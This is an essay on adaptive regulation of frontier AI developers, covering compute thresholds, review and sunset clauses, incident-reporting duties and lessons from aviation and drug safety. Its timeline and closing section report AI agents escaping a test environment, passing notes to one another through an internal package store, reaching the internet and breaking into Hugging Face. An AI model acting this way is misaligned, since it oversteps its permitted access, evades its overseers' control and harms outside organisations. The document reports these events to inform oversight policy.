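# Adaptive regulation of frontier AI developers and the race among competing labs

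## Why fixed rules and lone restraint both fall short

Under adaptive regulation, regulators plan in advance how they will revise requirements as evidence arrives. Governments have used it for air pollution, aircraft safety and medicines, and some policy writers now want it for frontier AI developers. These companies, also called labs, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies compete with them. The Chinese companies' best models are some months behind and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

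The cutoff for counting as a frontier AI developer is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, sets it at models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on broad tests of ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar twelve-month comparison. Both cutoffs move as the field advances. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, instead uses a fixed amount of computation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, and a "large" one also has annual revenue above $500 million.

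These laws address rare, very large harms. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to at least $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The EU's code of practice narrows this to four kinds of event, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control over an AI system; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data fall mostly under other laws, which regulate how people use a system rather than how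 a company builds it.

Lawmakers who want to prevent such events face what Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the pacing problem, in which technology moves faster than the rules and institutions meant to govern it (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for the most capable models applied from 2 August 2025 (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a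 year. On that estimate, a capability that was new when the Act passed would probably have been widely available more than a year before the first possible fine.

It has become hard even to describe the field in annual reports. The International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence for governments, first appeared in January 2025, and its team soon issued an interim update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report".

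### How one fixed number aged

The training-compute threshold is the clearest case of a rule falling behind. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, though a developer may rebut the presumption. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California, New York and Illinois have adopted the higher figure.

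Compute was a reasonable starting point for regulation. Caputo (2025) recounts in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that for several years developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from trillions of fragments of text. The gains were roughly predictable from the inputs. The chips and energy were scarce enough to trace, and only a few rich companies could afford them. A regulator could therefore tell before a model's release whether it was likely to be among the most capable, and leave other developers alone.

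That bargain has weakened in two ways. First, the threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the executive order was issued. The first to do so in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating current trends, the group expected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the lower European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. These projections could miss by a wide margin, but a fixed threshold will cover more models as computing power grows. Supervisors then have to spread their attention over hundreds of models, when lawmakers had a handful in mind.

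A very capable model can also stay under a compute threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This was possible because of advances in post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model's reasoning and behaviour. Developers used to spend about a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training, but new techniques from around September 2024 made post-training more effective. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

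If spending tracks compute, the total falls from 202 to 22, or about ninefold. A model that once needed 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would then need about 1.1 × 10^25 for the same abilities. That is far below California's threshold and barely above the European one. Epoch AI treats the saving as a rough estimate that varies with the test, and it expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. Compute and capability are therefore still linked, but loosely, and a legal definition based on a single compute figure can misclassify models when that figure is off by a factor of nine.

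Developers can also add capability after training has ended. A model often does better when it uses more inference, the computation it performs each time it answers, to sample many answers or reason at greater length. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 when the developer uses a lot of compute for inference. These figures are illustrative, but none of the threshold regimes Ansari compares attaches any obligation to inference. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, and get much of the ability with a fraction of the compute. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total, but this helps little because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance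 of AI Compute* (2026). Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that any measure taken at training time will become even less reliable if developers build models that keep learning from their users.

Ansari still recommends the threshold as a first screen, which seems right because it is easy to apply and a developer can calculate whether a model crosses it before anyone has tested the model. It becomes a problem when it is the only screen or when nobody updates it.

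The drafters of the AI Act anticipated the second danger. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and the Commission can do so by delegated act, using powers the law already gives it. By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026, with tens of models about to cross the threshold, the Commission had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold in the official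 text was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026.

An early version of California's SB 53 let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by rulemaking, so that the law would keep up with the technology, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators later removed that power to meet opponents' concerns. They instead required the state's Department of Technology to send the Legislature an annual report with recommendations, according to a later Assembly analysis. The department cannot change the definition itself, whereas the EU has a power to revise but no deadline for using it.

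### What makes regulation adaptive

In *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015), the International Risk Governance Council, a body that studies how institutions handle risk, reserves the term "planned adaptive regulation" for policies that meet two conditions. The policy must include both a commitment, made early in its design, to periodic re-evaluation and a systematic way to gather new information for those re-evaluations.

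The two conditions come from *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), an earlier survey of 32 American federal initiatives that supposedly kept old rules up to date. Only five qualified. McCray and colleagues excluded more than half because they could not confirm that an agency had carried out the initiative, or because it had never affected the substance of a rule. Some of the rest were "changing without learning", meaning that officials altered or repealed rules without a concerted effort to find out what the rules had done. Others were "learning without changing". The highway safety agency, for instance, actively studied its own past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

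The best of the five was the regulation of airborne particles. Congress required a scientific review of each air-quality standard every five years and funded a ten-year research programme to inform upcoming reviews of the particle standard. As the science improved, the Environmental Protection Agency narrowed its measurements from all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5, which do more harm. Across the wider air-quality programme, some revisions tightened standards and others relaxed them. The agency often missed its deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. The five-year timetable is discouraging for AI, because it would span several generations of models.

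Frequent amendment does not by itself make regulation adaptive. New York's frontier AI law at first covered distilled models. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 dropped them in favour of California's wording. Yet distillation remained as effective a way around a compute threshold as before. A legislature can rewrite a law every year in this way without learning anything. California's annual report carries the opposite risk, that officials will learn a good deal but the Legislature will leave the threshold unchanged.

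Companies invest less readily under rules that may change. The IRGC note acknowledges this drawback of revision but argues that change will come anyway, so companies can plan more easily for a review on a known schedule than for a rigid rule that lasts until a crisis forces an overhaul. This argument is persuasive only if the schedule and the grounds for revision are public in advance.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind regulate themselves through safety frameworks, which are published policies on how each company assesses severe risks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes all three as containing capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its security and its controls on release. These frameworks track risk more directly than a count of operations does, and a company can revise its own in weeks. But the same company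 writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. It can also rewrite the policy when following it becomes expensive, and its competitors have no duty to match it.

### Why no lab slows down alone

A lab that holds back alone so that safety work can catch up puts itself at a disadvantage, and if its rivals keep going, the world may be little safer for it. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies described this problem in a July 2026 joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. But they said that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI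 and Meta AI.

They asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request was narrower than a pause, because they wanted only the option of slowing down, which they believe does not yet exist.

Such testimony calls for some caution, because people who build a technology quickly have an interest in describing their speed as forced on them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But the signatories were asking for tools that would constrain their own employers, and other evidence supports their account. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as "now nearly indistinguishable from one another", so customers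 of a lab that paused could switch to a rival. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI chose a smaller training run for GPT-5 largely because matching GPT-4.5's scale would have taken too long while rivals were competing with it. If so, the race helped to weaken the link on which the compute threshold relies.

Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even though all would gain from cooperating. Whether or not that label fits, the obstacles to slowing down are clear. About 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, and American labs and officials fear handing the lead to China.

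Outdated rules and the race among labs are easier to solve together than separately. To replace a rule based on a count of computing operations with one that tracks risk more closely, a regulator needs safety data, such as test results, incident reports, audit findings and measures of the pace of progress. A few competing companies hold most of this data. A lab that looks hard for dangers and reports them may bring stricter duties on itself, while a rival that looks less carefully carries on as before. The labs also cannot bind each other, so they need an authority that can hold them all to the same pace. That authority will set the pace badly if it has poor data.

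Marchant and colleagues wrote in 2011, in a passage that the IRGC note reprints, that when law falls behind technology, the two basic options are to slow the technology or to improve the law's capacity to adapt. For frontier AI, the two options support each other. Slower development gives rule-makers time to learn, and rules that keep up with the evidence could give competing labs reason to believe that their rivals are slowing down too.

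Both options moved from theory into politics in the course of 2026:

- **3 February.** The second International AI Safety Report appeared. Bengio, its chair, called the gap between technical progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge", in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).
- **7 April.** Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, as Axios recounts.
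- **4 June.** Anthropic called openly for a mechanism that would let labs around the world pause together. No frontier lab had done so before, by the same account.
- **21 July.** OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. The employees' statement followed within days.
- **2 August.** The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.
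- **September.** Amodei called for the industry to slow down, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reported on the 12th. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, also called for pacing, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) on the 16th.
- **29 September.** Leading developers and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

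## Ways to write a rule that changes with the evidence

Anyone drafting an adaptive rule has to settle what evidence it will use, which parts of it can change, and who decides. Bennear and Wiener, two Duke University professors, sort the possible designs in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies* by what the regulator has to do once the rule is in force. Under planned adaptation, an official has to act before anything changes. Under what they call intrinsic adaptation, the adjustment is already written into the rule and happens without the regulator. Intrinsic adaptation is quicker but can only make changes that the drafters foresaw, so planned adaptation can reach more of the rule.

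### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger is the simplest intrinsic design. The legislature chooses a measurable quantity and a threshold, and specifies which requirement starts or stops when the quantity reaches that threshold. Nobody has to make a further decision except whoever certifies the measurement. Bennear and Wiener's example is the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in which a group of north-eastern US states sell carbon permits to power plants. When the permit price rises past a preset level, the states release extra permits from a reserve, which loosens the cap on emissions. They did so in 2014 and 2015. In 2021 most of them added the reverse mechanism, which withholds permits when the price falls too low.

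In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, urges legislatures to write AI laws that change with the evidence now, before they know how the technology will develop. For example, a ban on training models with material about human weaknesses, such as herd behaviour, could begin once models reach a chosen benchmark score, or it could tighten along a sliding scale. The labs' own safety frameworks already contain such "if-then" commitments, but Skladany considers them insufficient, partly because they carry no penalties.

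Regulators must choose the trigger quantity years ahead, which is difficult. Bennear and Wiener would use intrinsic adaptation only where the regulator already has enough data to set the thresholds, and regulators of frontier AI seldom do. The compute threshold was also a trigger, and it became a poor one over time. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite an older failure. In 1992 Congress tried to anticipate home taping with a law on audio recording, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Benchmark scores are also flawed as triggers because the developer who would bear the new duty trains the model and can influence its score.

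Someone needs the power to replace a trigger as well as to reset it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends that policymakers be able to discard any threshold's metric when it stops serving its purpose.

### Scheduled review and expiry

A scheduled review lets an agency decide whether and how to change a rule. On a known date, officials collect what they and others have learned since the last review, then keep, tighten, relax or redesign the rule. At least 20 US federal statutes call for review at set intervals, and at least 20 others call for it "periodically" or "from time to time", according to The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021). Agencies carry out reviews inconsistently, but they are more likely to do so when a statute requires it and gives the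 interval in years.

Vague wording lets agencies avoid reviewing rules. A 1980 law requires them to plan reviews of rules that have "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". Congress's auditors found that agencies used the unclear terms to leave rules out, as Bennear and Wiener (2021) recount in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*. Regular reviews also depend on funding. A board of the US National Academies used to revise its recommended daily allowances of nutrients about every five years, but that cycle ended after the National Institutes of Health stopped providing core funding in 1995. McCray and colleagues found that the board then had to assemble sponsors for each review separately.

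Bennear and Wiener reason that regulators should review a rule more often when the expected gains from learning are higher, and less often when reviews are more burdensome for the agency and everyone else. The review intervals in their sample of statutes run from one year to eight, and legislators rarely explain their choice. Annual review of an AI rule would therefore be frequent but not unprecedented. It would also take up the time of the few officials who understand the subject, which is an argument for reviewing the fast-moving parts of a rule every year and the rest less often.

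Under an expiry clause, often called a sunset clause, the legislature receives the evidence, and the whole rule lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons had a ten-year term and lapsed in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date forces the subject back onto the agenda, but legislators can decide on any grounds, and inaction favours whoever wants the rule gone. Expiry therefore suits emergency powers, which the public worries officials will keep too long, better than it suits safety duties that a developer would be glad to lose.

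### Delegated powers, and principles that harden into rules

With delegated rulemaking, the legislature sets the aim and outer limits of a rule and lets an agency rewrite the details when it sees reason to. The European Commission has this kind of power over the AI Act's compute threshold. The agency bases its changes on evidence it gathers or outsiders send in. In the United States, interested groups have had the right to ask an agency to amend a rule since 1946, and the agency must give reasons if it declines to consider the request.

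An agency with the power to revise its rules may have no motive to do so. McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted correcting its own rules. Where planned adaptation existed, outsiders had usually imposed it. Officials' reluctance was understandable, because they feared looking weak or politically pliable if they changed course, and they had barely enough money to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. Delegation therefore works better with a set review date. It also helps to separate the people who weigh the evidence from those who rewrite the rule, as all five programmes in the survey did, because officials who wrote a rule are poorly placed to judge whether it failed.

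Winter and Bullock would focus mostly on powers of this kind. They want governments to spend heavily now on expertise, access to information and flexible legal authority, but to hold back from substantive restrictions until a need is clear, because legislators find existing rules hard to undo and a capable regulator takes years to build. The plan depends on regulators having enough time to act between the warning and the harm. If dangerous abilities arrive within months of the first clear sign, even a well-staffed agency may still be drafting rules when it needs to act.

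A regulator that cannot yet tell which safety practices work can begin by stating the goal. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a specific protocol. Under the rule, developers know what they must do and the regulator can easily check whether they have done it, but the protocol may go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The principle still applies when techniques change, but it creates more uncertainty for developers and more work for whoever enforces it. The paper treats principles and rules as the ends of a scale. Policymakers can place each requirement anywhere on it and move it later.

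They recommend starting with mostly broad principles, though some requirements could be specific from the outset. Regulators and third parties would watch closely how developers comply, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Over time, the requirements would probably become more specific, based on what developers had tried and how well it had worked. The choice of method would thus pass gradually from the companies to the regulator.

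Seven assumptions support the recommendation:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are the people best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
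- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start. The assumptions are also in tension with one another. A lab under competitive pressure will tend to read a vague duty in the least demanding way it can defend, so the principles depend almost entirely on close oversight, as in bank supervision. Yet the regulators who must provide it are assumed to have too little expertise. Until they gain more, the principles may bind few labs other than the conscientious ones. The plan to add specific rules "over time" also needs a date, or an official with a duty to propose the first ones, because developers used to discretion will not ask to lose it.

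Broad language also does not help when a law's basic categories are wrong. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as medicine or policing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the model behind it could do medical, legal and clerical work. Even a broad reading of "purpose" could not cover such a model. The Act had not yet passed, so legislators were able to add a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

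### What one incident should change

Each of these designs needs some way to turn evidence into a decision. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain class of models is dangerous. Over some period, a dangerous class produces an incident with probability 0.6 and a harmless class with probability 0.1. Out of 1,000 such classes, 50 would be dangerous and 30 of those would produce an incident. Of the 950 harmless ones, 95 would. An incident therefore points to a dangerous class in 30 cases out of 125:

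P(dangerous | incident) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24%

Whether a 24% chance of danger justifies a stricter rule depends on the stakes. If tightening the rule imposes a burden of 1 and prevents a harm of 10 when the models are dangerous, the expected benefit exceeds the burden when the chance of danger is above 10%. The regulator should therefore leave the rule alone at 5% and tighten it at 24%, after one incident, even though the models are still probably harmless.

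The absence of an incident is also evidence, and it lowers the chance of danger to 20 in 875, or 2.3%. If half of all incidents go unreported, a period without reports lowers the chance only to 3.7%, because some of the classes without reports have had incidents that nobody disclosed. A report still raises the chance to 24%, provided that the missing reports are spread evenly between dangerous and harmless models. But developers may well under-report unevenly. If the regulator heard of every incident from harmless models and only a quarter of those from dangerous ones, a report would raise the chance to about 7% and the absence of one would leave it near 5%. Neither figure reaches 10%, so the reporting system would never give this regulator a reason to act.

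The same numbers can be used to calculate the value of reporting. Without any reports, the regulator does nothing and expects a loss of 0.5 (5% of 10). With full reporting, it tightens the rule after an incident, which lowers the expected loss to about 0.33, including the cost of tightening and the harm that still occurs. If half the incidents go unreported at random, the expected loss falls only to about 0.41, so the regulator gets half the benefit of full reporting.

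By the same calculation, the regulator should act sooner when the harm is much larger. If the harm is 100 instead of 10, the regulator should act when the probability is above 1%, so it should already have tightened the rule at the original 5%, before any incident. A quiet period that lowers the probability to 2.3% would not justify relaxing the rule. Waiting for incidents is a poor policy when the first one may be the catastrophe. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, but for extreme risks it recommends that regulators first specify the extreme outcomes and then use scenarios to imagine them before they occur. In the example, a dangerous result in a laboratory test or a near miss could replace the incident, with its own pair of probabilities.

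### Why rules should loosen as well as tighten

Suppose the regulator tightens the rule when the estimated chance that the models are dangerous is 24%, and then sees no further evidence of danger. The estimate falls with each period that passes without such evidence, and once it drops below 10%, the strict rule does more harm than good.

| Quiet periods since the incident | Chance of danger if all incidents reach the regulator | Chance of danger if half do |
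|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 6% | 15% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 4 | 1% | 9% |

With full reporting, the regulator can relax the rule after two quiet periods. If half the incidents go unreported, it has to wait for four, so poor reporting keeps developers as a group under strict rules for longer. The figures in the table hold only if the tighter rule does not itself prevent incidents. If it does, a period may be quiet only because the safeguards work, and the regulator would need other evidence, such as tests of the model with the safeguards removed, before lifting them.

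Loosening a rule saves money, but its effect on how much evidence developers produce may matter more. If rules can only tighten, a developer does best to find no new evidence. If it can also earn relief by showing that a danger is absent, it has a reason to pay for the tests. McCray and colleagues argue more generally that when everyone regards a decision as permanent, agencies and outside funders have little reason to pay for research on whether it was right.

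Bennear and Wiener warn that firms may resist complying with a rule if they expect a later review to relax it. A regulator could reduce this temptation by counting, at that review, only evidence from developers that have complied in the meantime.

### How aviation and medicine learned from failures

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975, and in 1976 it had NASA take over collecting the reports, because pilots were unlikely to confide in the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences.

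NASA still removes names and identifying details before it shares a report, and the FAA still waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, though accidents and crimes are not covered. Crews, controllers and mechanics have filed well over a million reports, and NASA sends out alerts about hazards it finds in them. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can show that a hazard exists but not how often it occurs. The regulator in the worked example could therefore use such reports to learn of incidents, but could infer little from a period without reports.

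A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It was once part of the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics said the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations for fixing them. Congress made the board independent the following year. The board cannot change rules itself, but by the time of McCray and colleagues' survey it had issued well over 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had adopted more than 80% of them. An investigator without power over the rules can evidently get them changed if it is competent, public and independent of the regulator.

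Drug regulators have learned more slowly. Clinical trials follow fairly small groups of fairly healthy people, so some dangers appear only after approval. For years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on doctors to report side effects, which meant a busy doctor had to suspect a drug he or she had prescribed and fill in a form. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking an older drug, and a warning was added to the label in 2002. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine proposed a review of all the evidence on each new drug after five years on the market. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order further studies and label changes after approval.

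The FDA has also approved some medicines in stages since 1992. It can approve a drug for a serious illness on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. Withdrawing such a drug has proved much slower than approving it. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirming trial found no benefit in 2019 and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the drug kept its approval until April 2023. A few months earlier, Congress had let the FDA require companies to start the confirming trial before approval, and had shortened the withdrawal process.

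*Lessons of the Past* (Oye 2016) describes a fuller version called adaptive licensing. The regulator approves a drug earlier but only for the patients with the best balance of benefit and risk, follows them through registries and electronic health records, and then widens or narrows the licence. A staged release of an AI model, first to a few monitored customers and then more widely, would follow the same plan. The plan would fail for open-weight models because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas pharmacies will stop selling a drug if the regulator revokes its approval. A regulator therefore has to obtain any evidence it wants on an open-weight model before release.

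### Whether changing rules destroy predictability

Bennear and Wiener quote the legal scholar Roscoe Pound, who wrote in 1923 that "the law must be stable, and yet it cannot stand still". The prospect of a changing rule deters investment most where companies must spend before they know what the rule will be. A lab that commits billions of dollars to a data centre cannot get the money back if the regulator tightens the rules the next year. Officials may also hesitate to punish a company for breaking a rule that they might soon soften. McCray and colleagues speculate that regulated firms would prefer a poorly conceived rule to a changing one that defeats their business plans.

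Supporters of adaptive rules usually reply that legislators can fix the procedure for changing a rule even when they cannot fix the rule itself. The US Federal Reserve's committee, for example, changes interest rates at scheduled meetings. Borrowers still sign 30-year mortgages without knowing the next rate, because they know when the decision will come, who will make it and roughly which figures will influence it. Skladany similarly argues that setting out triggers in advance in AI law would spare labs from guessing how governments will respond to each new development.

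Some designs make a lab's duties easier to predict than others. If a rule has a known trigger, a lab can work out its future duties from its own plans. If a review is scheduled, the lab knows the date and the criteria but not the result. Under broad principles, a lab may not be sure even of its present duties, and a timetable won't fix that until the regulator writes something more specific. Large developers can probably cope with this uncertainty, as Schuett and colleagues assume, but a small company that has just crossed a threshold might not.

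The objection also overstates the stability of fixed rules, because legislators rewrite those too, often for reasons unrelated to evidence. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), commenting on the dispute over whether to revise the EU's AI Act under American pressure, observes that some rules endure while others change with the political climate. A review clause cannot prevent that, but it gives opponents of a rule a regular occasion to make their case, which may make them more willing to accept a first version. Bennear and Wiener count this among the benefits of periodic review.

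Emergencies are harder to reconcile with a fixed procedure. A regulator that learns of a serious danger in March cannot wait for a review in October, but companies fear the discretion it would need to act at once. One compromise is to let the regulator impose an emergency requirement immediately, on stated grounds, but have it lapse after a few months unless the regulator confirms it through the ordinary procedure. Emergency requirements could still surprise developers, but they would know how long each one could last without a full hearing of the evidence.

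## What safety data regulators receive

Regulators need evidence to run an adaptive rule, and most of the evidence about frontier AI comes from inside the companies that develop it. Until recently, few laws required those companies to share it. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute compares the three states' laws and argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

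*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's SB 53, presents the law as a way out of a dilemma in which lawmakers risk locking in bad policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets developers choose their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. If that is its purpose, the law should be judged by how much officials learn from it.

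### The duties, law by law

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the independent AI evaluator METR, lists four kinds. Two are death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model, and death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The third is a catastrophic risk that comes about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke deception.

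New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers much less time to report incidents. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* lists examples of such incidents, including access to model weights that causes harm and loss of control that ends in death. Illinois passed the third law, SB 315. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, its definitions, duties and enforcement are nearly identical to those of the other two, but it also requires large developers to undergo independent audits.

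In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duty to report, and the code of practice sets the deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| Law | Who must report | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to weights; a catastrophic risk that comes about; deception that subverts the developer's controls | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | Only an annual aggregate |
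| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Close to California's list | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Reports are confidential |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; in the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay"; code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Reports are confidential |

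The required contents of incident reports differ more than the deadlines do. A Californian report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not allow the state to demand a follow-up. Signatories of the European code must explain the root cause and the chain of events, send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An official could learn a good deal from these European reports about whether an incident was isolated or a sign of a problem in a whole class of models, but very little from a Californian report.

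Regulators also receive some information when nothing has gone wrong. Large developers in California must publish their safety frameworks and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes a weakness in the summary requirement, which covers only the assessments a developer chooses to conduct. A developer that examines its internal risks less closely therefore has less to report.

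Employees are another source. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing risk if they tell California's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Other state law protects any California employee who reports a breach of the law. In the EU, the AI Office runs an online tool for whistleblowers. These channels work best when a company has broken a rule or an employee foresees a disaster, so they may not bring in reports of near misses that no law covers.

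### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in a technical report that August. The first signs had come two months earlier. The agents fetched software packages from an internal store called Artifactory so that they would not need to connect to the internet directly. On 8 May an agent that could not complete its task tried to break out through the store. Within a week other agents were using the store to leave one another notes. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around the same time an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

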